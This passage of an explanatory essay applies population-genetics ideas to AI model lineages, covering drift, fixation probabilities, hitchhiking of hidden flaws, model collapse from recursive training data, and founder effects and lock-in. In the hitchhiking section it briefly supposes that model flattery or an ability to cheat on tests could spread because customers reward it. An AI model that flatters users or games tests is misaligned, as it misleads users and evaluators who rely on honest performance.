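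| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Random draws, on average | 0.875 | 8 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 1 |

The first row matters for AI because if every developer replaces its model with one successor of its own, there is no drift between lineages, however few there are. Drift begins when developers close or split, or when they build on one another's models.

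Lineages with very few successors hardly raise Ne. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives examples with ten parents that average 7.5 offspring each. Ne is 10.1 when every parent has either 5 or 10 offspring, but 1.8 when two parents have 50 and 25 and the others have none. If the second parent instead has 19 and six of the others have one each, Ne rises only to 2.0. In a survey that Deffner and colleagues cite, Ne ranges from 0.19 times the census size in a pine to 3.69 times in a mosquito. Human Ne is only about 10,000, despite a population of around 8 billion, possibly because of past bottlenecks.

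A bottleneck has a lasting effect because lost diversity does not return when numbers recover. Over several generations, Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the population sizes. For sizes of 10, 10, 2 and 10, this is 4/(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2 + 1/10) = 5, although the ordinary average is 8. The harmonic mean slightly overestimates Ne here, since the actual sequence keeps 36 per cent of the diversity and a constant population of five would keep 41 per cent.

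Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size (Ne) is about 92. If one learner in ten invents something new, they expect this population to have 41 variants of a cultural trait, compared with 223 in a population that stayed at 500. Similarly, a financial crash might leave only two of ten AI developers. If eight new firms then built on the survivors' published weights, there would be ten developers again, but all their models would descend from only two sets of weights.

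### The chance that a new variant takes over

A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the standard approximation, which Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived, for a variant that starts as a single copy:

*u* = (1 − e^(−2*s*Ne/*N*)) / (1 − e^(−2*s*Ne))

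Suppose Ne equals *N* and the variant has a five per cent advantage (*s* = 0.05). Among eight lineages, its chance of takeover, *u*, is (1 − e^(−0.1))/(1 − e^(−0.8)), or about 0.17, compared with 0.125 without the advantage. In a population of a million, *u* is about 0.095 with the advantage and one in a million without it. The advantage multiplies the chance of takeover by about 1.4 among eight lineages and by about 95,000 in a population of a million.

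| *s* | *N* = 8 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.086 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.134 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

Even in a large population, a new variant with a five per cent advantage usually dies out. It has about a 35 per cent chance of leaving no copies in its first generation alone. If it becomes common, chance is unlikely to remove it. A variant with a five per cent disadvantage almost never takes over a population of a thousand, but among eight lineages it does so about one time in twelve. The geneticist Michael Lynch, one of Joshi's co-authors, has argued that complex genomes evolved partly because slightly harmful changes can persist in small populations.

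Selection is generally weak when *s* is well below 1/Ne, and a variant then becomes fixed about as often as it would by chance alone. When *s* is well above 1/Ne, selection matters much more than drift. For an Ne of eight, 1/Ne is 0.125, so selection for a five per cent advantage is fairly weak. If unequal success cuts Ne to four, the chance that a variant with this advantage takes over drops from 0.17 to 0.15.

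No sharp line separates cases where drift dominates from cases where selection does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* lists proposed cutoffs of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for Ne multiplied by *s*. In this example the product is 0.4, which is above the first cutoff and below the other two. The philosophers Hayley Clatterbuck and Elliott Sober and the biologist Richard Lewontin argue that it makes no sense to ask whether drift or selection dominates, because the range of likely outcomes depends on both population size and advantage. The fixation probability avoids this dispute because it combines population size and advantage without assigning each a share of the outcome.

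### How far to trust the formula

The formula holds rigorously only for large populations and weak selection, according to *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*. No exact formula is known for a finite Wright–Fisher population, according to *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013), but a computer can calculate a small population's probabilities one generation at a time. For eight lineages and a five per cent advantage, this calculation and the formula both give a fixation probability of about 0.17. If the variant doubles its carriers' chance of being a parent, the formula gives 0.86, but the correct figure is about 0.78. Strong selection causes errors in large populations too. For a ten per cent advantage in a population of a thousand, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives an approximate value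 of 0.1813 and an exact value of 0.1761.

The choice of model matters more for small advantages. In the Moran process, one individual dies at a time and another's offspring replaces it, which is arguably closer to the AI industry, where developers release models at different times. Its exact formula gives the five per cent variant a probability of about 0.15 of taking over among eight lineages. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* derives the ratio between the fixation probabilities of an advantage and an equal disadvantage in this process, *u*(*s*)/*u*(−*s*) = e^((*N*−1)*s*). For *s* = 0.05, the helpful variant is 1.4 times as likely to take over as the equally harmful one among eight lineages, and more than 10²¹ times as likely in a population of a thousand.

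Other models, such as Harris's equations for self-designing programs, leave out drift. Biologists often describe such models as having an infinite population. Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, argues that this is a figure of speech, because a variant cannot make up a share such as one half of a literally infinite population. The phrase means only that the modeller has ignored drift. Having a million running instances does not justify ignoring drift if developers and customers are choosing among eight lineages.

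According to Joshi and colleagues, a variant that makes the whole population grow can have a chance of fixation well above the standard figure, especially if the growth comes while the variant is still rare. A developer that released a good open model, and so helped new firms start, might give that model's traits a similar boost.

### Which differences between AI models are large enough

Market shares give a rough idea of how large *s* can be for AI lineages. Meta's share on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in a year. Even if Meta had kept one per cent, its odds would have fallen by a factor of about 59, which over two six-month generations implies an *s* of about −0.87. That is far beyond the dividing line for eight lineages. This is an extreme case, and usage is not the same as descent, but it suggests that selection between AI models can be much stronger than in most natural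 populations.

Price and capability can probably produce differences of this size. A customer with a large bill has good reason to switch to a model that does the same work at half the price, and a model that cannot write working code will lose programmers to one that can.

Tone is less likely to decide a purchase. If a fondness for certain phrases raises the success of one of eight lineages by one per cent, its chance of replacing the others rises from 0.125 to 0.134. Some values affect purchases more than others. Companies avoid models that insult customers, so selection for politeness may be strong, but few buyers will ask how a model weighs animals' interests against human convenience. A trait like that could become universal because the lineage that had it happened to survive.

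Hidden flaws also vary in their selection coefficient, *s*. A weakness that appears only in rare circumstances may have an *s* close to zero until someone finds it. But flattery that customers enjoy, or an ability to cheat on tests, could help a lineage win customers, and if the flaw spreads for that reason, the cause is selection rather than drift.

### Hitchhiking

A trait that does nothing for its carrier can also spread by accompanying a successful trait, which biologists call hitchhiking. When a helpful mutation spreads, the gene variants near it on the same chromosome spread with it. The biologist John Gillespie called the random element in this process "genetic draft", because the helpful mutation arises near a particular neutral variant by chance. He argued that draft depends less on population size than drift does.

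Suppose one of eight AI lineages has a capability that gives it a 20 per cent advantage and a hidden flaw that gives it a five per cent disadvantage. Its net advantage is about 14 per cent, and it takes over, flaw included, with probability 0.27. A lineage with only the flaw would take over with probability 0.086. In a population of a million, the flaw would have almost no chance of spreading to the whole population alone, but a probability of 0.24 when paired with the capability. Having more lineages would therefore give little protection against this kind of hitchhiking.

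Hitchhiking is likely to be strong among derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen models are the parents of most new derivatives on Hugging Face, and developers may choose them for their performance or range of sizes. Each derivative starts with all the parent's weights, including any habits the developer didn't consider when choosing the parent. In sexual species, the reshuffling of genes gradually separates a hitchhiking gene from the beneficial gene it spread with. Copying a model's weights doesn't reshuffle them, so an unwanted habit remains until further training happens to change it or a developer notices and removes it.

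Evidence about descent could help distinguish these explanations. If a tone spreads because customers like it, it should spread in several unrelated lineages. If it is hitchhiking, it should spread only with a capability that is itself spreading, and should become less common when developers reproduce that capability without copying the weights. If it spreads by drift, the lineages that carry it need not be better than their rivals at anything.

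### Are business decisions random?

An obvious objection to applying drift to AI is that drift is random, while a few executives decide which models to continue and have reasons for their choices. For example, a company may test five base models for a month before choosing one.

In biology, a process can be random and still have causes. The philosopher John Beatty describes drift as indiscriminate sampling, in which physical differences between individuals do not affect which of them become parents. Sampling that depends on such differences is selection. Jonathan Hodge and Roberta Millstein made the distinction explicitly causal by requiring that, in drift, inherited differences be causally irrelevant to reproductive success. Hodge gives the example of a colour-blind predator, which may hunt with great care but still chooses its prey without regard to colour.

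A company that picks the cheapest base model discriminates by price but not by tone. Price is then under selection, and by Millstein's criterion tone is better described as hitchhiking than as drifting. If a developer closes because its founders quarrel, none of its models' inherited traits caused the closure, so all of those traits are subject to drift. In both cases, knowing whether anyone acted deliberately is not enough to tell selection from drift.

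Matthen argues in *Drift and "Statistically Abstractive Explanation"* that drift looks uncertain because the explanation leaves out relevant details, and that the events themselves may be determined. A historian with access to a company's emails might explain exactly why it dropped a model. A population geneticist ignores such details to describe what happens across many cases, and so can give only probabilities.

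Brandon, in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, objects that Millstein's distinction leaves most real cases uncategorised. He regards drift as any departure from the expected result caused by sampling error. Suppose a slightly better model disappears because one large customer narrowly preferred its rival. Brandon would call this drift, while Millstein would call it an unlikely outcome of selection. The calculated chance of takeover is the same under both descriptions.

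The objection is stronger against the model's numerical predictions. The Wright–Fisher model assumes that each draw is independent, but companies may consult the same test results or copy each other's choices. One lineage can then gain far more successors than the model would normally allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clatterbuck points out that models permitting such large families make different predictions. An analyst should therefore calculate Ne from the number of successors each lineage actually leaves, though the estimate will be very uncertain with only a handful of decisions per generation.

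Biologists have also struggled to identify drift, and in the 1950s they argued about whether it explained the varied shell colours of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. Maxime Lamotte examined more than 900 populations and found that small ones differed from one another more than large ones did, as expected under drift. He also accepted that camouflage gave some colours an advantage. Nobody can repeat this test on frontier AI models, because it requires many populations and there is only one industry to observe.

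### Why one number may not serve every trait

Drift also affects traits that people learn from one another. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the Wright–Fisher model to culture by letting people learn from teachers and peers as well as parents. Deffner and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people to study how this affects Ne, counting those who learn a trait from someone as that person's cultural offspring.

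When all 1,000 people learned from a small group of role models chosen at random each generation, Ne equalled the size of that group. Networks with a few very well-connected people also lowered Ne. But when people learned mainly within small local clusters, Ne rose above 1,000, because influence spread more evenly than in random copying.

Deffner and colleagues conclude that each trait has its own Ne, because people may learn different traits from different sources. The same eight AI developers could also have several Ne values. If they all take a network design from one published paper, Ne for that design is 1. If they learn a training method from two leading companies, Ne for that method is 2, and only an advantage well above 50 per cent would clearly outweigh drift. If each company passes its own model's tone to a single successor, tone does not drift between companies, though it may still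 change within each line because training data are sampled.

A high effective population size (Ne) does not guarantee diversity. When Deffner and colleagues made people favour the most common variant, Ne fell sharply and then rose back to almost 1,000. By then nearly everyone had the same variant, so nearly everyone was equally likely to pass it on. When people favoured rare variants, Ne was lower than under random copying but diversity was higher. A little migration between two populations also raised diversity without changing Ne.

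New variants can make up for a low Ne. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the long-run diversity of a trait, without selection, as θ = 2Neμ, where μ is the chance that a new variant appears each time someone passes the trait on. Halving Ne therefore has no effect on θ if μ doubles. AI developers change much about their models in each generation, so they could keep the traits they work on varied even with few lineages. Traits that nobody is trying to vary are less likely to benefit.

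Even for a single trait, Ne depends on how it is measured. Suppose two base models have 1,000 derivatives between them, each made from one of the two at random. Two derivatives have about an even chance of sharing a parent, so Ne is 2 by a measure based on shared parents. But with so many derivatives, each family's share will stay close to half, and a measure based on random changes in shares gives an Ne of 1,000. The first measure is more useful for estimating how many derivatives might share an inherited flaw.

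## Drift when models are trained on the output of models

When a developer trains a new model on text that an older one wrote, chance can remove traits from the line of models, even if each model has exactly one successor. Here the population is the training sample, and its members are the pieces of text, or the facts, skills and turns of phrase they contain. If the new model learns from only 10,000 of the older model's answers, the population is 10,000, even if the older model answers a hundred million questions a day.

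Developers often train models on the output of models deliberately. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models produced more than 98 per cent of the data for alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves towards users.

### How rare items disappear

The developer samples text from the parent model, trains a child to match that sample, and then repeats the process with the child as the parent. Suppose the parent mentions a certain village in one of every 100,000 answers. A sample of 100,000 answers will contain one mention on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it will contain none. A sample of that size is practically certain to include a subject that comes up in one answer in a hundred. In general, a sample of *n* answers misses an item of frequency *p* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

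If the child model exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, it cannot output the name of a village missing from that sample, so the loss is permanent.

OpenAI's main releases from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra span eleven steps, counted here as generations. In the extreme case where each model learns only from the one before, an item that starts with one copy in the sample would have about an 85 per cent chance of disappearing over eleven generations. The chance would be about 21 per cent with ten copies and negligible with a hundred.

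### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the resulting decline "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Of the three sources of error they identify, only finite sampling is drift. The other two are models that cannot represent the data exactly and imperfect training methods.

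Researchers fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, and used that to fine-tune the next model. When they used no original data after the first round, later models became worse at predicting real text. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

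Drift does not fully explain these results. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual text was less likely to appear even without drift. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) warns that settings which favour probable words remove rare items from the next training set. Later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written, and these new errors are more like mutations than losses through drift.

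### Keeping the old data

In the harshest version of the loop, each new dataset replaces the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) compared this with adding each new dataset to all the earlier ones. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Errors on held-out stories rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

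Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers let the replacement datasets grow at the same rate but filled them entirely with generated stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered.

They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If datasets of equal size accumulate, the newest makes up 1/*i* of the data in generation *i*, and its errors add an amount proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds a similar amount and the error grows indefinitely.

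Some rare items can be lost even when the average error is limited. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences between the faces, but the generated pictures seemed to lose details such as glasses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. For example, one image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Some researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while others said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare data seriously, but they consider the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistic because developers do not delete all their old data.

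Under a stricter definition, model collapse occurs when generated text reduces the benefit of collecting more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which more data can stop improving a model when as little as 0.1 per cent of the training set is generated. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still stop falling as its training set grows.

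### Gilestro's inheritance model

Gilestro treats what a model has learned as a list of items, each with a frequency. An item can be a fact, a capability or a way of behaving. A child model draws *n* items from its parent's distribution, sometimes with *m* items of verified real data, and adopts the frequencies in the combined sample. Without real data, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, with the training sample in place of the population. Diversity is again the chance that two randomly chosen items differ.

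Real networks do not copy frequencies exactly, so Gilestro also ran the loop with trained networks. Two networks that generate sequences "smoothed" the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, but they also kept false items in circulation. An image network "sharpened" the distribution by favouring common items, and lost diversity faster. Gilestro reproduced each departure from drift by adding one adjustable quantity to the model. Smoothing acts like mutation, while sharpening is more like the preference for common variants in Deffner's simulations of human learning.

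The image network drew handwritten digits of thirty kinds, ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses. Gilestro trained each new copy only on digits that the previous copy had drawn. Within fifteen generations, only one blurred shape remained. The network's bias towards common shapes contributed to this loss, so the result does not measure drift alone. When real digits made up about ten per cent of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds survived.

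### How much real data is enough

In the simple model, real data act like immigrants arriving from a large population that never changes. If the *m* real samples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that survives in the long run is about

2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

The formula follows from tracing two randomly chosen items back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that both came from the same sampled item is about 1/*n*, in which case they match. The chance that at least one came from real data is about 2*m*/*n*, in which case they differ as often as two real items would. Diversity therefore depends on which event happens first, and the odds are 2*m* to 1 in favour of real data, regardless of *n*.

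Including one real sample in each generation's training data keeps two thirds of the diversity, and including ten keeps 95 per cent, however many samples the child model inherits. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, for keeping small populations from losing too much variation.

The result is much less informative about any particular item. An item of frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* real samples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−*mp*), which is only 63 per cent when *m* is 1/*p*. The table shows the difference for an item that makes up one in 10,000 of the real data.

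| Real samples per generation | Diversity kept in the long run | Chance that the rare item appears among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.99% | 95% |

To keep such an item, a developer therefore needs at least about 10,000 real samples in every generation. Even then, the next round of sampling may miss it, because a single real copy enters a much larger pool.

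The two columns differ because this measure of diversity depends mostly on common items. Suppose ten common subjects make up 99 per cent of a model's output in equal parts, and a thousand rare subjects make up the rest. If all the rare subjects vanish, diversity falls only from 0.902 to 0.900. Gilestro's claim that ten real examples keep 95 per cent of "the variety" is correct by this measure, but it would be a poor guide for a developer worried about rare diseases or minority languages.

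With a million inherited samples and ten real ones, diversity would take tens of thousands of generations to approach its final level. Even with no real data, drift would remove only about 0.001 per cent of diversity over eleven generations. For AI models with large training samples, the more immediate risk is therefore the loss of items with only a few copies.

Choosing real data carefully can make a limited supply more effective against drift. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, then used the same number of real samples either on one topic or across all ten. Concentrating the samples on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them out preserved seven per cent.

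### Borrowing a lost item from another lineage

A developer may also be able to recover a lost item from another line of models. Suppose each of eight lines has a one-half probability of keeping an item. If their losses are independent, the probability that at least one line keeps it is 99.6 per cent. By Gilestro's formula, a correlation of 0.3 between their losses reduces this to 85 per cent. Recovery is therefore less reliable when the lines are trained on the same generated text.

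Recovering the item is harder than finding it. One method is to merge two models by averaging their weights, but this may weaken a skill that only one parent has. Gilestro tested repeated merging with three lines of small language models that each learned one new skill per generation. After six generations, lines that never merged averaged 80 per cent accuracy across the six skills, while lines that merged with one another every generation fell to 27 per cent. Lines that rejected any merge scoring below the unchanged parent avoided this loss, reaching 79 per cent, but gained no lasting advantage over lines that never merged.

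### When all models share one body of text

Models from different companies can also be part of the same loop if their output is posted on the web and they are trained on web text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this with n-gram models, which generate each word based on the few words before it. For example, a three-word model follows "Sherlock Holmes" with one of the words that followed that name in its source text. These models are far simpler than modern language models, but Riis can calculate their behaviour exactly.

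His first theorem covers publication without any filter. In each generation, newly generated words replace a fraction α of a text with a fixed number of positions, *M*. If the models generate words independently, a rare word that fills *k* of these positions eventually disappears with probability 1 − *k*/*M* and otherwise takes over the text. This probability does not depend on α, but replacing a quarter of the text each generation instead of all of it delays the loss by making the effective population size about 2.3 times as large.

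This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's finding that old data protect later models, which applies when new data are added without deleting the old. In Riis's theorem, the size of the text is fixed, so new words gradually overwrite the originals. If a random quarter is replaced in each generation, only about three per cent of the original text remains after twelve generations.

Riis also ran the loop on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After twelve generations of full replacement, 41 to 47 per cent of each author's vocabulary survived, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the three-word sequences. A sequence is easier to lose because all its words can survive without appearing together again. With half of Doyle's text replaced in each generation, 84 per cent of his vocabulary survived.

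The first theorem also covers an infinitely large body of text, where chance has no effect. Many patterns can then persist indefinitely. For example, in text made only of the symbols 0 and 1, a two-symbol model reproduces any mixture of pairs in which 01 is as common as 10.

The second theorem concerns how text is selected for publication. Riis considers models that look several words ahead before publishing. If they apply no standard of quality, the text becomes what he calls "shallow", with only patterns that a model with a short memory could produce, and looking ahead stops being useful. Longer patterns can survive if text is selected for something that requires them, such as being a valid proof or a program that passes its tests.

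Riis illustrates this with an artificial language of five symbols. After 40 generations without a quality standard, almost no structure remained beyond what a three-symbol model could reproduce. With a standard, the difference between the text and such a model's output settled at 2.57 bits per five-symbol block, out of a possible 4.64. But most of the new text in this run came from a fixed target that already contained longer patterns. The run confirms that a strong enough standard can maintain structure, but it does not show that editors or search engines apply one.

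According to the third theorem, a model trained to predict the published text learns the effects of this selection without repeating it. However, Riis points out that if people publish only finished proofs, later models may become good at writing proofs but have few failed attempts from which to learn how to search for them. Selection can also reduce variety. When Riis filtered the Doyle text for passages that his model could continue without shortening its memory, the output became more repetitive.

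### What remains untested at frontier scale

The language models in the Shumailov and Gerstgrasser experiments had at most 125 million weights. Gilestro used language models with up to seven billion weights, but studied merging rather than repeated training on generated samples. Riis does not claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models. It is therefore unknown whether the formulas predict losses in a frontier model.

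The size of the relevant sample is also uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. In a sample that large, even an obscure fact may appear hundreds of times, so drift would hardly affect it. Later training can use far fewer examples, so rare habits of tone or judgement may be more likely to be lost than common facts.

Networks may also depart from simple copying in ways that help them. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theoretical model in which successive learners converge on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading. It covers only linear networks, so it does not show what larger models would do.

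Checking generated data could prevent much of the damage where a computer can reject wrong answers, but it does not ensure that unusual correct answers remain in the data. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that existing remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has reliable labels. A developer collecting text from the open web may meet none of these conditions.

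A direct test would track a list of rare facts and skills through several generations of large models, with a known amount of real data in each generation's training set. Separating chance losses from the effects of the training method would require several such series, and training them would be very expensive at frontier scale.

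## Founder effects and chance in which lineages persist

A line of AI models may last because it is better than its rivals. This is selection, and a superior rival should displace the line. A line may also last because it arrived early and other people built on it. This is a founder effect, and the line may hold its place even after better rivals appear. Or a line may last because its owner decided to keep it, in which case it could disappear as soon as the owner changes plans. These causes can combine, since companies usually prefer to keep products that sell.

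A single history is rarely enough to determine why some lineages persisted and others did not. Biologists have the same difficulty with life on Earth, but they can rerun small parts of evolution in a laboratory.

### Gould's tape and the citrate experiment

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve a second time. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) note that Gould described two thought experiments. In one, life restarts from identical conditions, so any difference in the outcome is due to chance. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the start, which tests how much later events depend on earlier ones.

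Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* all descend from one clone and live in identical conditions, so they come close to repeated runs of evolution from the same starting point. All twelve grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Many of the same genes have mutated in different populations, though rarely at the same DNA letter.

The main exception is the ability to grow on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. One population gained this ability after about 31,000 generations, and its size then increased several-fold. None of the other eleven had gained it by generation 65,000. The cause might have been a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or the ability might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had.

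Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of every population at regular intervals, so Blount and colleagues could test these explanations. They replayed the population's evolution thousands of times, starting from samples taken at 16 different points. The ability evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. A single rare mutation should have been about as likely in the early samples as in the later ones, so this result supports the explanation that the ability depended on earlier mutations.

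In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) measured how useful the first step towards eating citrate would have been at different times. They inserted the necessary genetic change into strains from throughout the population's history. The change gave the ancestor a fitness advantage of about one per cent, close to the smallest difference they could detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. In the strain where the change actually arose, its advantage was 2.2 per cent.

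The first step was therefore never very valuable by itself. Early in the experiment, cells that took it would have lost to cells with larger improvements in their use of glucose. By 31,000 generations those improvements had slowed, so the citrate-eating cells survived long enough to acquire further mutations that made eating citrate highly valuable.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the ability to eat citrate depended on a rare history in Lenski's experiment. When they gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, mutants that could eat it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. When they repeated Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, the mutants appeared after one or two transfers. They used a different strain, K12. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that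 stops it from recovering a useful by-product of eating citrate. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve of Lenski's populations would probably have gained the ability quickly if he had started with K12.

Their experiments are good evidence that the ability is not inherently difficult to evolve, but history is still part of the explanation. If Minnich and Hovde are right, a defect in the founding cell held back all twelve populations for tens of thousands of generations, which is a clear founder effect.

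### When evolution repeats itself

Replays can also show that an apparently lucky winner had an advantage. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage displaced another even though its early members were less fit. When researchers restarted evolution from early cells of both lineages, the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. As in Harris's model of self-designing programs, a lineage's long-run success depended on the descendants it could produce as well as its immediate performance.

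Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations with the same ancestor usually adapted in similar ways, especially in overall fitness, but the underlying genetic changes varied more. Selection can also erase the effects of earlier history. For example, bacteria from Lenski's twelve populations initially differed greatly in how well they grew on the sugar maltose, but became similarly fit after 1,000 generations on it. Selection is less likely to erase these effects when populations have been separate for longer or have lived in less similar environments.

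### Increasing returns and lock-in

Adoption can make a technology more useful. If many programmers use a base model, they write tools for it and fix its problems, which attracts more programmers. Economists call this increasing returns.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies that compete in this way. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In a numerical version in Puffert's *Path dependence*, buyers initially value their favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1. At first everyone buys their favourite. But once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even buyers whose favourite is B do better with A, and no one chooses B again. On average, one technology gains such a lead after about 440 buyers, and only the order in which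 they arrived determines which one.

The losing technology may also be better in the long run. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but every ten adoptions of A add 1 to its value, while every ten adoptions of B add 3. After 90 adoptions each, A would be worth 19 and B 31. But the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next adopter, so no one ever adopts B.

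The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions that together make such an outcome persist: parts that must fit one another, increasing returns, and investments that are costly to reverse. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines for the trained typists, which led more typists to learn QWERTY. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned whether this was a costly mistake, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most two to six per cent more efficient.

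They also argued that the owner of a better technology can prevent lock-in by selling it below cost until enough people have adopted it. AI developers do something similar when they give away weights or offer free trials. Meta gave new developers $20 of free use in July 2026, according to CNA's *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers*. But Puffert replies that this requires foresight, which people often lack when a technology is new. An AI developer can hardly know which of its research methods will be best after five more years of work.

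### An urn with two base models

A simple random process called a Pólya urn shows how much early luck alone can increase a base model's share of derivatives. Suppose base models A and B are equally good and each has one derivative. New derivatives appear one at a time, and each builds on A or B with a probability equal to that model's current share of derivatives.

The first newcomer chooses A with probability 1/2. If it does, A has two of the three derivatives, and the second newcomer chooses A with probability 2/3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they choose differently.

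The same pattern holds for any number of newcomers. Any particular order in which *k* of *n* newcomers choose A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. The probability that exactly *k* newcomers choose A is the product of these, which is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*. With 999 newcomers, the chance that none choose A is 1/1,000, the same as the chance that 500 do or that all 999 do. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

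On average, the leading model ends up with three quarters of the derivatives, although neither model is better. One time in five, it ends up with more than 90 per cent. The early choices matter most. If A has seven of the first ten derivatives, its share will typically move by about 14 percentage points before it settles, compared with less than five if it has 70 of the first 100.

A difference in quality can take a long time to outweigh this luck. Suppose A is slightly better, so each of its derivatives attracts newcomers ten per cent more strongly than each of B's. A's share will eventually approach 100 per cent, but by a standard approximation, B has a 35 per cent chance of leading after 1,000 derivatives and about a 22 per cent chance after a million.

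The Qwen family's 69 per cent share of new derivatives could therefore owe much to luck. In an urn with two equal base models, the leader settles at 69 per cent or more in 62 per cent of cases. With six base models that start together, this happens only about two per cent of the time, so how much luck could explain depends on how many real alternatives developers had. The urn also describes Meta poorly. A share based on many past choices should hardly move, but Meta's share of use on OpenRouter collapsed within a year, so its early popularity did not protect it.

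### Hardware and tools

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. The transformer may be an example. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once. Graphics chips, which perform many calculations in parallel, were already common when the design appeared.

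Other designs came before the transformer, so it did not win merely by being early. But its success has given chip makers a reason to build hardware around it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The situation meets David's conditions fairly well, because chips and software must be compatible and new chips are expensive to design. However, the warning is based on argument rather than measurement, and the transformer might also have won on other hardware.

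Tools written for an early model can outlast its popularity. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running Meta's first Llama model on ordinary computers. He and other volunteers later extended it to Qwen and many other model families. Llama therefore had a lasting influence on how people run open models, although the shared tool also made it easier to switch from Llama to other models.

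### Why users stay

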